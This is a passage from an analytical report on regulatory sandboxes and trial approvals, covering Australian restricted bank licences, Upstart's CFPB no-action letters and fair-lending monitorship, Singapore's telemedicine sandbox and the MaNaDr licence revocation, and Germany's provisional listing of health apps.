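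Under these rules, a bank that spends A$3 million a month must start with A$27 million and keep at least A$18 million. With no income or new capital, it would reach that minimum in three months. The reserve alone is therefore not meant to carry a bank for two years, and much depends on whether APRA believes the bank's plan. To help it judge, APRA wants each applicant to declare near the end of the process how fast it is spending money, how long its capital will last and when it expects to raise more. This information would have been useful in assessing both Xinja and Volt.

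The draft keeps part of the 2021 launch requirement and drops the rest:

| | 2018 | 2021 | Draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-earning product | No launch required | Limited launch | Earning revenue from at least one product open to the public |
| Deposit product | No launch required | Limited launch | "Operationally ready" to accept deposits |
| Planned closure | Exit plan and resolution reserve | Fuller plan that considers returning deposits | At least one credible way to close while solvent |
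| Time allowed | Two years under restriction | Two years under restriction | 12 months to meet the criteria |

The new test for lending is stricter than the 2021 test because the product must be earning money, not just exist. APRA's *Draft Licensing Guidelines* (2026) are looser and refer to being "operationally ready to offer" such products. That would be a return to assessing readiness on paper, but only the criteria are binding.

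APRA has gone back to judging whether a firm is ready to take deposits. It has little choice, since a firm may not take deposits without a licence, and the restricted licence made a small trial possible. Applicants must have independent experts validate their computer systems, and APRA inspects their offices and questions their boards. These checks can reveal a lot, but not how fast deposits will arrive when a bank offers an attractive rate. Such an inflow overwhelmed Xinja. APRA could still limit a new bank's deposits for the first year or two by attaching conditions to its full licence, but the draft criteria do not require this.

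## Upstart's credit model: when the tested product keeps changing

A start-up bank in Australia had up to two years to get one business ready for one decision, but a lender that relies on machine learning may change how it judges borrowers several times in that period. The American company Upstart did this while it held no-action letters from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal law on consumer finance. In 2022 Upstart gave up its second letter so that it could change its model without waiting for the CFPB's review.

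### Two letters

Upstart runs an online platform that banks and other lenders use to make personal loans. Its model estimates how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, and uses those estimates to set an interest rate or turn the applicant down. The model uses information about education and employment as well as ordinary credit records.

The education data created a legal risk. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A model that ignores race can still break the law through "disparate impact" if it puts one group at a disadvantage when a less discriminatory model would meet the lender's needs about as well. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) pointed out that regulators expected statistical tests for disparate impact but had not settled which results would count as unjustified.

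Upstart received the CFPB's first no-action letter in September 2017. D'Angelo (2017), the CFPB official who signed it, wrote that staff had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the Act. He also wrote that the CFPB had not determined whether the model was lawful. The letter lasted three years and covered the model only as Upstart had described it in its request and in a confidential compliance plan. Staff could withdraw the letter if Upstart altered any material feature of the product. According to LexBlog's *CFPB issues no-action letter to alternative credit lending platform* (2017), Upstart had to notify the CFPB before it considered new variables.

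The second letter, in November 2020, was meant to last another three years and gave Upstart more protection. The CFPB itself, and not only its staff, undertook not to act, and it extended the promise to the law on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In return, Upstart accepted more duties. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020) lists the ones that the CFPB made public. Upstart had to:

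- notify the CFPB of significant changes to the model before making them
- supply technical documentation and regular reports on how its customers and the model's performance were changing
- test the model regularly for adverse effects on particular groups, and for how accurately it predicted each group's repayments
- look for alternative models that would discriminate less and still meet its business needs
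- compare its model with other credit models to see which gave more people access to credit
- give the CFPB access to the software code that carried out this plan

The published conditions did not limit how much Upstart's partners could lend. In 2021 they made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB. By contrast, an Australian bank with a restricted licence could hold at most A$2 million in deposits.

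### The comparison with a traditional model

In *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (2019), the CFPB published some results from the first letter. Upstart had compared its model's decisions with those of a hypothetical model that used only traditional credit information and no machine learning. Its own model approved 27% more applicants, at interest rates 16% lower on average.

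| Applicants | Increase in approvals over the traditional model |
|---|---|
| All | 27% |
| Credit scores of 620 to 660 | About 100% |
| Under 25 years old | 32% |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% |
| Each tested race, ethnicity and sex group | 23% to 29% |

Upstart supplied all these figures, and the CFPB did not replicate the analysis. Upstart also built the traditional model used for comparison, based on its own approximation of the variables that traditional lenders use. If that approximation was poor, the comparison would make Upstart's model look better than it was.

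The comparison could not separate the effect of the education and employment data from the effect of machine learning, because the traditional model used neither. If most of the gain came from machine learning, Upstart could have dropped the controversial education data and kept most of the gain. The published highlights also gave no default rates, so readers could not tell whether the additional borrowers were able to repay.

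The results by group also could not settle whether the model was fair. Suppose a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If a new model approves 27% more of each group, the rates rise to 63.5% and 50.8%, but Black applicants are still only 80% as likely to be approved as white applicants. The CFPB reported that the tests showed no disparities needing further analysis under the compliance plan, but those tests measured whether Upstart's model was worse than the traditional one, so a model that preserved an old disparity could pass.

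The figures also went out of date quickly. In its 2020 application, Upstart gave the 27% as its result for 2018 and reported 44% for 2019. Whether the model had improved or different people were applying, the CFPB's published number no longer described Upstart's lending.

### Education data and the independent monitor

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*. The report concluded that Upstart charged more to applicants who had attended colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students than to otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Several senators also wrote to the company with concerns about education data.

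Upstart then switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group, so that these colleges, as a group, counted the same as others. On 1 December 2020, a day after the CFPB issued the second letter, Upstart agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model independently.

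The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), takes no position on the original accusation. The monitor tested the model only after Upstart had changed its treatment of colleges, and did not try to measure the effect of those changes.

The monitor looked for individual variables that were useful to the model mainly because they stood in for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no evidence of any. However, variables in a machine-learning model can together stand in for race even when none does so alone, and the monitor's method could not detect such combinations.

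The monitor investigated further when a group's approval rate was less than 90% of a comparison group's. Black applicants' approval rate was below 90% of white applicants'. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern. Under the monitor's method, the approval gap required a search for a less discriminatory model, though such a gap does not prove that a lender broke the law.

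Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two candidate models. Model 2 narrowed the gap for Black applicants and predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model, but it was 4.8 points worse on Upstart's confidential measure of error, which also covers early repayment. Model 4 brought every group to 0.90 or above in the monitor's analysis but was 15.3 points worse on the same measure. If Upstart's predictions were exactly right, lenders and investors could expect about 3.6% less profit under Model 2 and 12.2% less under Model 4.

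Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. The monitor estimated that the measured error of Upstart's existing model would typically vary by about 10 points either way between samples of loans. It therefore considered Model 2 acceptable and would not have recommended Model 4. Upstart preferred to run both models on the same loans and measure the difference directly. It argued that its business depended on accurate predictions, because without them lenders and investors would take their money elsewhere.

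Upstart's method is the better way to tell which of two models is more accurate. If one model does five points worse than the other on nearly every sample, it is probably less accurate, however much both scores vary from sample to sample. Another problem with the monitor's range is that it shrinks from about 10 points to 5 if Upstart uses 15 test samples instead of 5, even though a given loss of accuracy costs investors the same either way.

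But the monitor was right that a measurable difference may be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to build it but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor had used some information from the later loans to design the alternative, so this evidence is only suggestive. The monitor also warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, because it has already tuned its existing model for accuracy.

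Upstart could have avoided some of this argument by deciding beforehand how large a loss it would accept. According to the monitor, some lenders already do this, and may use the same limit they use to decide when to rebuild an ageing model. Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but the two sides were still at an impasse when the monitoring ended in March 2024. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), Upstart maintained that its own measures achieved the same fairness objectives, a claim the monitor had not verified.

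### How the second letter ended

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. On 27 May, according to Banking Dive, Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, which meant it would expire three days later. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and terminated it on 8 June.

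Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) reports that the CFPB worried the public would take the letter as proof that the model complied with the law. To keep the letter in force responsibly, the agency would have to examine the model and any changes more rigorously, which would take more time and staff. It agreed with Upstart that such a review "would prevent them from making quick business decisions".

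An Upstart executive said the company needed to keep its model accurate while the economy was changing. This is a fair point, since a model trained on past repayments can misjudge borrowers when prices or employment change. At the 2021 rate, Upstart's partners would have made about 157,000 loans in the 44 days between the notice and the request to end the letter. If the old model was out of date, the wait could have harmed borrowers and investors.

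Upstart may have had another reason for leaving besides the slow review. In its public explanation, Upstart also mentioned that the CFPB was moving away from special arrangements with individual companies, which made the letter less valuable.

When a firm withdraws from a sandbox, its product usually leaves the market or returns to development, but Upstart kept lending after it withdrew. Only the special supervision ended. Upstart no longer had to notify the CFPB before changing its model, though the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applied and the private monitor was still working. Nobody had decided that the model was ready to leave special supervision. After receiving Upstart's reports for almost five years, the CFPB said it had not done the analysis needed to determine whether the model was lawful.

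### Approving a version or a process

A regulator that approves a product based on a test has evidence about the version tested. If the firm must wait for a new review before every important change, it may have to keep using a model it knows how to improve, but if it can make changes freely, the evidence gradually stops applying to the model in use. Developers of general-purpose AI models face the same choice when they update a model already in general use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

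By 2020, Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in six years, along with many minor ones. At that pace, a three-year letter would cover four or five major versions. If the CFPB took three months to review each, Upstart would spend more than one of those three years waiting.

The independent monitor had the same difficulty as the CFPB. By the time it finished analysing Model 2, Upstart had already updated the model that Model 2 was supposed to replace. The monitor would otherwise probably have recommended Model 2. Instead, it recommended that Upstart apply the same search to each future version.

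Testing the whole updated model is safer than reviewing only the new variables, though slower. Upstart's model had more than 800 variables by 2020, and a new variable that looks harmless could reveal an applicant's race when combined with the existing ones. A computer can run the tests quickly once somebody has chosen them and set the pass marks.

A regulator could therefore approve the process for changing a model. The firm would run a fixed set of tests before each update and could release any version that passed, but would have to wait for a review if one failed. Upstart already tests for disparities before every update, so its routine would not change much. The regulator would still need to check the firm's work, for example by testing some versions on loan records the firm had never seen. It would also have to revise the tests occasionally, because a firm that builds dozens of versions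 against the same test may learn to pass it without making the model fairer.

The process also needs an agreed criterion. Upstart and the monitor agreed on how to measure the gap in approvals and when to look for a fairer model, but not on when Upstart had to adopt one. Automated testing cannot resolve that disagreement. A regulator or a court would have to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up for fairness.

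### Payactiv and the value of a regulator's name

The CFPB was concerned about appearing to endorse Upstart, and in the same month it had a similar concern about Payactiv. Payactiv offers "earned wage access", which lets employees draw the wages they have earned before payday arrives. In December 2020 the CFPB gave it an approval order under a separate programme, the Compliance Assistance Sandbox. The order protected Payactiv for two years from liability under the Truth in Lending Act, which governs the disclosure of credit terms, partly because the CFPB did not regard the product as credit.

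JD Supra reports that on 3 June 2022 the CFPB warned Payactiv that it might end the order because the company had wrongly suggested in public that the CFPB endorsed it. Payactiv replied that it had already changed its wording early in 2021. American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv’s sandbox approval order* quotes the company as saying that it replaced "CFPB-approved" with a statement that it had an "approval order from CFPB".

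The CFPB terminated the order on 30 June because Payactiv had asked to leave on 21 June, not as a punishment. Payactiv wanted to change its fees, and the CFPB would have had to amend the order first. Like Upstart, Payactiv chose to give up its protection rather than wait for a review.

Payactiv's original phrase, "CFPB-approved", was partly true, because the CFPB had found that specified conduct complied with specified legal provisions. It made no such finding for Upstart. But an employee who read the phrase could easily have believed that the agency had checked the fees and recommended the product. The CFPB could have reduced the confusion by choosing a name other than "approval order", or by giving companies a standard sentence for their advertising.

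Such misunderstandings also make supervision harder. Firms in the British sandbox told Deloitte that acceptance made them more credible with investors, and an American company had the same reason to mention its letter. As the public relies more on a regulator's name, the regulator has to check the product more thoroughly, and each update takes longer.

In May 2022 the CFPB replaced the office that had run both programmes and called the programmes ineffective. By mid-June it had not rescinded either one, and Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the bureau was still accepting applications. The CFPB's policy may be different in late 2026.

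## Singapore's telemedicine sandbox and the MaNaDr clinic

In Singapore's sandbox for video consultations with doctors, the important changes came after the test had ended, whereas Upstart changed its model while the CFPB was still supervising it. One participant, MaNaDr, later received three times as many requests in a month as all 11 participants had handled in nearly three years. In December 2024 the Ministry of Health revoked its clinic's licence, largely because so many of its video calls had lasted a minute or less.

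### A sandbox for a whole activity

Singapore used to license medical care by the premises where it took place, so the law did not cover a doctor who saw patients through an app. The Ministry of Health wanted to learn what could go wrong with such services and then license them under a new law, the Healthcare Services Act. In April 2018 it opened a sandbox for them, the first under its Licensing Experimentation and Adaptation Programme.

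According to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *MOH Launches First Regulatory Sandbox to Support Development of Telemedicine* (2018), the first two participants were WhiteCoat and RingMD. RingMD charged S$20 for a video call, after which the patient could have medicine delivered and receive an electronic medical certificate, the note an employee shows to claim sick leave.

The ministry described the limits on participants only in general terms, as "clear boundary conditions, data governance measures and risk mitigation strategies". It announced no cap on the number of patients. RingMD expected the ministry to use aggregated data from the sandbox to understand the market before licensing began.

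The ministry closed the sandbox in February 2021 because it considered the objectives met. Its *Voluntary Listing of Direct Telemedicine Service Providers* (2021) reports that the participants had given more than 40,000 consultations with "no major patient safety issues or complaints reported". The ministry also interviewed doctors and patients and worked out a set of controls with the participants. For example, doctors should use live video to confirm who the patient is and to notice visible symptoms, and should ask where the patient is in case they need an ambulance. Live video later became a legal requirement. The Sunday Times quotes the rule that consultations must use "two-way, interactive, audio-visual communications in real time".

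The Singapore ministry decided that it had learned enough about telemedicine and then opened it to all providers on the same terms, whereas the FCA handles exits firm by firm. Almost 500 providers were already on a new voluntary list when the sandbox closed, and very few of them had taken part in the sandbox. To join, a provider had to declare that it followed the ministry's measures, and its doctors had to complete online training.

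The list was a substitute for licences that did not yet exist. Baker McKenzie's *Healthcare Newsletter* (2018) had reported that the sandbox would last until participants could obtain a licence under the new Act. But the ministry's *Licensing Telemedicine Service under HCSA* shows that licensing began on 26 June 2023, 28 months after the sandbox closed.

### MaNaDr was a graduate

MaNaDr graduated from the sandbox but later failed. It joined on 7 September 2018, according to Baker McKenzie, and offered both video consultations and house calls. Mobile-health Network Solutions' *Form F-1* (2024), its parent company's filing for American investors, also describes the group as one of the 11 organisations invited to take part.

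However, the ministry reported no separate exit decision for MaNaDr or any other participant. The licence it later revoked belonged to a subsidiary, MaNaDr Clinic, and the group's clinic business began only in September 2022, a year and a half after the sandbox closed. The case is therefore also evidence about the regime that the sandbox produced, which let a participant enter the open market without passing an individual test.

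### What the ministry found

On 16 August 2024, after several complaints, the ministry ordered the clinic to stop all teleconsultations. It gave its first findings in *MaNaDr Clinic Instructed to Stop Provision of Outpatient Medical Services via Teleconsultation* (2024). In one sampled month, more than 100,000 consultations involved a video call of a minute or less, and the shortest lasted one second. More than 1,500 patients received medical certificates at least five times in a month, and one patient received 19. Some case notes were far too detailed to have come from such a short call, while others were almost empty.

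The ministry did not say how many consultations the clinic held that month. Mobile-health Network Solutions (2024) reported 70% more telemedicine cases in the year to June 2024 than in the year before. The total for that year averages about 129,000 cases a month. If the sampled month was typical, more than three-quarters of the consultations had a minute or less of video. This is a rough estimate because the month may have been unusually busy.

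A short video call can still be part of adequate care, because patients could also send text messages and photos through the app, and a doctor may need very little time to renew a familiar prescription. But these reasons hardly explain a one-second call, and they are implausible for most of 100,000 calls.

In October the ministry announced that it intended to revoke the licence and would refer 41 doctors to the Singapore Medical Council, which disciplines the profession. According to *Regulatory Action Against MaNaDr Clinic and Doctors Involved In Potential Professional Misconduct* (2024), 13 of them had worked for MaNaDr while employed in public healthcare, without their employers' permission. Most had consulted with MaNaDr's patients while on duty in their public jobs. Five of the 13 had since left the public sector. Of the other eight, seven lost their jobs and one faced lesser disciplinary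 action.

The clinic had 14 days to respond. The ministry considered its arguments and revoked the licence on 20 December. In *Revocation of MaNaDr Clinic Pte Ltd's Licence to Provide Outpatient Medical Services* (2024), it cited "an entrenched culture of disregard" for ethical and clinical standards and a lack of effective internal oversight.

The referrals were not findings of guilt. In January 2025 the ministry told parliament that the medical council's review was still under way.

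The company said little in public about the findings. Mobile-health Network Solutions told investors in its *Form 6-K* (2024) that the clinic's in-person work had brought in less than 2% of group revenue, and that other clinics in its network were now treating most of the online patients. At a press conference in April 2025, reporters asked the chief executive, Siaw Tung Yeng, why nobody had detected the lapses earlier. *MaNaDr must ensure regulatory compliance regardless of its corporate structure* (Goh, 2025) reports that Siaw described the clinic and the app as separate businesses that ran independently. The ministry replied in *Clarifications on Claims Made by MaNaDr* (2025) that Siaw himself had held the two posts responsible for the clinic's daily management and clinical oversight.

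### More patients at a lower price

Over the entire sandbox, the 11 participants averaged about 3,600 consultations each. In October 2023 MaNaDr received more than 120,000 requests, or about 3,900 a day.

MaNaDr's income had also changed. The table uses the consultation numbers and revenue in the company's filing, and the amounts per consultation are calculated from them.

| Year to June | Government cases | Revenue per case | Private consultations | Revenue per consultation |
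|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 113,000 | US$41 | 176,000 | US$8.60 |
| 2023 | 5,000 | US$25 | 908,000 | US$7.40 |

During the pandemic, the government had paid MaNaDr to treat COVID-19 patients and migrant workers. When that work ended, the company turned to private patients, who paid far less. It handled three times as many consultations as the year before, but average revenue per consultation fell from about US$21 to US$7.50, and gross profit fell by 43%.

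Almost all of this growth came after the sandbox closed and before licensing began, when the ministry was no longer testing MaNaDr as a sandbox participant and had not yet assessed it for a telemedicine licence.

Low prices push doctors to spend less time with each patient. By September 2023 the medical team had more than 1,000 members, most of them locums, who fill in temporarily. The ministry did not say how the clinic paid them. If it paid US$5 per consultation, a locum would earn US$20 an hour from 15-minute consultations and US$150 an hour from two-minute ones.

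Patients could also have reasons to prefer a quick call. The app had a separate option for people who wanted a medical certificate but no medicine, and someone who just wants a day off has little reason to want a careful examination. MaNaDr asked patients to rate their consultations to give doctors an incentive to improve. But a doctor who issues certificates after asking few questions could still get high ratings, so the app's 4.8 and 4.9 stars are weak evidence of the quality of its medical care.

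On paper, the company had three levels of quality control. Doctors on duty graded consultations, medical directors reviewed those with low grades, and a training department and an expert committee ruled on the problem cases. The first level is the weak point, because if most of the doctors doing the grading also make very short calls, such calls will seem normal to them and few cases will reach the directors. Checking call lengths would have revealed the problem much faster, and the company had the records, which the ministry later used.

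### What the sandbox could not show

The ministry's main evidence of safety, the absence of major complaints, was a poor guide to this kind of failure. A patient who wants a certificate and gets one in 30 seconds has no reason to complain. The harm falls on the employer, or on a patient whose illness the doctor missed and who may never trace it to the call. The company likewise reported no malpractice claims from July 2020 to December 2022.

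Vetting the people in charge would probably not have helped either. According to the company's filing, Siaw served on a national telemedicine advisory committee and on a disciplinary tribunal of the medical council, and received a public service medal in 2023.

When the ministry closed the sandbox, it published no figures for call length or certificates per patient, so it is unclear whether it looked at them. If it only studied aggregated data, the average could have hidden one provider's hurried calls. The rule on live video did not ensure proper consultations, because a doctor can turn on the camera and still end the call before examining the patient.

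If the ministry had made call length an exit criterion, MaNaDr might well have met it, because the company had far fewer patients then and knew that the ministry was interested in how it treated them. The ministry needed to keep measuring call length after the exit, when the company had more patients and a stronger reason to hurry.

Call length is also a poor pass mark. After the revocation, MaNaDr began requiring consultations of at least a minute before a doctor could issue a certificate. The ministry replied that a call longer than a minute is not necessarily adequate, since the time needed depends on the patient and the illness. A doctor at another telehealth operator warned in The New Paper's *MaNaDr lapses a wake-up call to maintain ethical standards* that staff could simply leave the recording running.

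The measure is more useful as a warning sign. A regulator could collect call lengths and certificate numbers from every large provider each month, without announcing a threshold, and then read the case notes of the doctors with the shortest calls. It could also require a new review whenever a provider's volume reaches ten times what it was at the last assessment.

### The minister's defence

Health Minister Ong Ye Kung told parliament in November 2024 that Singapore did not need to review its telemedicine standards. According to a newspaper report carried by Magzter, he argued that "regulatory frameworks do not eradicate offences, which is impossible", and that their purpose is to let the authorities correct bad practices promptly.

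He was right that the standards already covered this behaviour. Doctors had an ethical duty to assess patients properly, and the clinic had to supervise them, so another rule against careless consultations would have added little. The ministry also acted quickly once it had evidence. It stopped the teleconsultations before finishing its investigation and revoked the licence four months later.

The ministry has not said when the problem began, so it is unclear whether it was caught promptly. The complaints arrived in the few months before August 2024. By then telemedicine licensing had been in force for almost 14 months, and MaNaDr had been receiving more than 120,000 requests a month since at least October 2023. At the rate in the sampled month, each month of delay meant another 100,000 very short calls.

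The case is also weak evidence for routine audits, because complaints prompted the investigation. But in a January 2025 reply to parliament, *Inappropriate Telemedicine Practices*, the ministry credited its regular audits and enforcement work with leading to investigations of eight telemedicine providers, including MaNaDr. It had concluded three of the cases, which ended in the revocation of MaNaDr's licence, a short suspension and a stern warning.

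Eight is few compared with the nearly 500 providers on the 2021 list. But MaNaDr had the largest telehealth app in Singapore by daily consultations in the first half of 2023, so its failure affected far more patients than one would expect from the number of providers involved. An audit programme that started with the largest providers would have reached MaNaDr first, while one that chose providers at random could easily have missed it for years.

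### After the revocation

The ministry responded mainly with more enforcement. It promised to audit other clinics that offered teleconsultations, particularly through platforms such as MaNaDr's. Human Resources Online describes a proposed rule that would require each medical certificate to show the doctor's name and registration number. Clinics could then no longer offer "anonymised" certificates, and an employer could notice if the same doctor kept signing its employees' certificates.

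The Sunday Times checked more directly by consulting seven platforms that offered weight-loss drugs, and found two instances in which the cameras were off. The ministry could use the same method, with its own staff posing as patients. Providers would find this harder to prepare for than an inspection because they would not know which patients were staff.

The revocation also left the app in operation. Under the Act, the ministry licenses the doctors and organisations that provide care, but a company that only supplies them with software needs no licence. In April 2025 The Straits Times found that patients could still use MaNaDr to consult doctors at other licensed clinics. The company had said in December that its teleconsultation revenue had recovered to about 55% of its earlier peak. Reuters' *Mobile-Health Network Solutions Reports FY2025 Revenue of $7.7 Million* (2025) reports that total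 revenue fell 45% in the year to June 2025. The company attributed the fall to a "strategic exit from legacy clinic operations", although the ministry had closed the clinic.

Licensing whoever treats the patient makes it clear who must answer for the treatment. But the platform also has a lot of control. MaNaDr's filing shows that it routes patients to doctors, collects their ratings and reserves the right to change outside doctors' prices and how they perform their services. A clinic that takes over MaNaDr's patients at the same prices will face much the same pressure to keep calls short. The ministry could address this without licensing software companies. It could allow clinics to use only platforms that give them a full record of every call and provide it to the ministry on request.

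## Germany's health apps: a deadline to prove benefit

Singapore's health ministry took the absence of major complaints as evidence that telemedicine was safe. Germany requires much stronger evidence for the health apps its insurers pay for. The maker usually has one or two years to show in a comparative study that patients benefit. If it doesn't, the insurers stop paying.

Since 2020, German doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe health apps known as DiGA, after the German for "digital health applications". The statutory health insurers, which cover most of the population, pay for them. An app can join the list of reimbursable apps provisionally before its maker has proved that it works, and the maker then gathers evidence while patients use it. A provisional listing works much like a sandbox, though Germany does not call it one. The maker sells a new product for a limited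 time under a relaxed rule, and a public body decides at the end whether the app may stay on the list.

### Listing first, proof later

The maker applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM). The app must already carry a CE mark as a medical device, which it needs for sale in the European Union. BfArM (2021) says it checks what the maker claims about the product, from data protection to ease of use, and considers the evidence of benefit. It works from documents (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)*). The review usually takes three months, and according to Service Bremen, a government information site, BfArM can add up to three more in justified cases.

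If the evidence is good enough, BfArM lists the app permanently. If not, the maker can apply for a provisional listing of up to 12 months and must present a plan for a study to supply the missing proof. Apps in risk class IIb, which could do more harm than those in lower classes, became eligible in 2024. They cannot get a provisional listing, so their makers must prove the benefit before the first prescription.

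BfArM can extend the trial period once, by up to another 12 months. According to RegDesk, a consultancy that summarises BfArM's guidance, the maker must apply early, explain why it could not produce the evidence in time and show credibly that it will do so with the extension. BfArM can refuse the extension. When the trial period ends, BfArM either makes the listing permanent or removes the app.

According to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers, BfArM "should" remove an app from the list if its maker has not proved a benefit after 24 months at most. Removal is the default, but BfArM has to decide on it, and the maker can challenge the decision in court. Removal ends only the reimbursement. The CE mark comes from a separate procedure, so the company can keep selling the app to anyone willing to pay.

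Doctors can prescribe a provisionally listed app as often as they like, although a price cap may apply once patients have used it 2,000 times in its first year. Australia, by contrast, limited its restricted banks to A$2 million in deposits. M-sense Migräne, an app that never proved its benefit and that BfArM later removed, cost insurers €1.67 million in its first year, which is roughly 7,600 prescriptions at its list price of about €220.

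### What counts as proof

The maker must show a "positive care effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in how care works for the patient. The improvements mentioned in *Challenges and Alternatives to Evaluation Methods and Regulation Approaches for Medical Apps* include better coordinated treatment and patients understanding their health better.

The evidence must be quantitative and must compare users of the app with non-users. Zapp and colleagues list randomised trials, which assign patients to groups by chance; cohort studies, which follow groups formed in some other way; and meta-analyses, which pool earlier results. BfArM does not accept case reports or expert opinion. The law does not explicitly require a randomised trial, but makers have found it the safest way to pass. SVDGV, the app makers' trade association, reports in its *DiGA-Report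 2025* (2026) that makers submitted a randomised trial for every permanently listed app.

Firms in the British financial sandbox could count sign-ups as a measure of success, whereas a German app with 100,000 satisfied users would still fail if its maker had no comparison group. But the maker chooses which benefit to claim and proposes how to measure it, so two apps for the same illness may pass by showing quite different outcomes.

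### How the trials ended

GKV-Spitzenverband counted 74 apps that had joined the list by the end of 2025.

| Route | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |
| Provisional, trial still running | 10 |

Of the 50 apps whose trials had ended, 68% became permanent. About one in five of the permanent apps kept only part of the scope that BfArM had first listed, so BfArM can also approve an app for a narrower scope than its maker wanted. Seven of the 16 removals came in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

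A year earlier, 35 trials had ended, and 26 of them (74%) had led to a permanent listing. GKV-Spitzenverband said at the time that only about half of provisional apps succeed. The share is close to half only if the total includes the 21 apps that were still on trial, or if apps with a reduced scope count as failures.

The insurers also say, correctly, that all 16 removed apps had failed to prove a benefit, but the circumstances differed. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare*, a 2025 analysis of BfArM's published decisions, found that BfArM had judged the evidence insufficient for six apps. Makers had asked to withdraw four others, and the study of one more had not finished in time. (These add up to 11, one more than the analysis's percentages imply.) A withdrawal does not by itself show that a study found no benefit, though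 a maker that has seen disappointing data has a good reason to withdraw before BfArM rules.

The 12-month limit has rarely been binding. Of the 34 apps that GKV-Spitzenverband lists as having passed, only four did so within 12 months. Fifteen took exactly 24 months and two took longer. A year is short for a company that must recruit patients, follow them for several months, and analyse and submit the results. If nearly every maker needs the extension, the legislator could set a longer period at the outset and allow far fewer exceptions.

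### An app that passed and an app that failed

levidex, an app for people with multiple sclerosis, was the most expensive on the list. Its maker charged €2,077.40 for a one-off licence. BfArM made the listing permanent after a trial of 29 months, five months beyond the legal maximum, and the insurers paid the maker's price throughout.

The price then fell to €247.81. GKV-Spitzenverband presents this as a cut of 88%, but the new price covers only 90 days of use. A patient who used levidex for a year would need four 90-day periods, costing about €991 in total, which makes the cut closer to 52%. That is still a large cut for an app that had just proved its benefit, and it suggests that the original price had little to do with what the app was worth.

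sinCephalea, an app meant to prevent migraines, joined the list provisionally in October 2022 at €690. BfArM removed it 24 months later because, in its view, the maker had not demonstrated a positive care effect. The maker went to court and won an interim order, so BfArM had to list the app again, once more on a provisional basis. In February 2025, while the case was still running, the company entered insolvency proceedings. BfArM removed the app for good on 22 January 2026, after a higher court had ruled, more than three years after the first listing.

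The insurers may be owed over €10 million for sinCephalea, but they do not expect to get it. They report how long each of the two cases lasted and what it cost, but not the size or results of the trials, so readers can learn more from the cases about the deadline than about how BfArM weighs evidence.

A maker should be able to contest a removal, because BfArM can misjudge a study and a wrong decision could destroy a small company. But the interim order also kept the full price in place. A better rule would let patients keep using the app during the case while insurers paid roughly the average negotiated price, and the maker could collect the difference if it won.

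### How good the trials are

The requirement has produced trials that might never have taken place otherwise. Reviewers have found serious weaknesses in many of them.

Zapp and colleagues examined 16 publications on the quality of this evidence. The review by Schreiter and colleagues covered the most trials, 39, all randomised. In 29 of these, participants or researchers knew who was using the app, or the report did not say whether they knew. Of the 36 trials whose comparison group the review describes, 22 compared the app with a waiting list, whose members receive the app only after the study, and 12 with standard treatment.

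Most of the trials also rely on patients to report their own symptoms. Patients who know they have received a new treatment may feel better, or say they do, for that reason alone. Suppose depression scores fall by six points among people who use an app and by two among people on the waiting list, so the app's measured benefit is four points. If a sham app with no therapeutic content would have lowered scores by five, the therapy accounts for only one of the six. People on a waiting list may also rate their health more pessimistically because they are still waiting for help, which would further inflate the app's measured benefit.

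Some researchers therefore want makers to test against placebo apps. This would separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of expecting it to work, but insurers need to know whether patients do better with the app than they would without it. A waiting list is a realistic comparison for patients who would otherwise wait months to see a psychotherapist, but a trial against one doesn't show whether a doctor should prescribe the app or ordinary treatment to someone who could start ordinary treatment tomorrow. *Digital health applications and the fast-track pathway to public health coverage* (Lantzsch, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2022) studied the early listing decisions and, according to Zapp and colleagues, concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the apps had any advantage over conventional treatment.

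High dropout rates are harder to excuse. In some trials up to 60% of participants left, and on average more people left the app group than the control group. Suppose 100 people receive an app and 60 of them leave the study. If 24 of the remaining 40 improve, the app appears to help 60% of its users. But if nobody who left improved, the true share is 24%, which is worse than a control group in which 30% improved. Statisticians can estimate the missing results, but with so many missing, the estimate depends mostly on their assumptions.

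Kolominsky-Rabas and Dietzel (2025), in *PD19 Next Generation Methods*, assessed the randomised trials behind six permanently listed apps for mental and neurological conditions. They rated all six at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in. They found no protocol published in advance for most of the apps. Without a protocol, outsiders cannot check whether a maker measured several outcomes and then reported the one that looked best.

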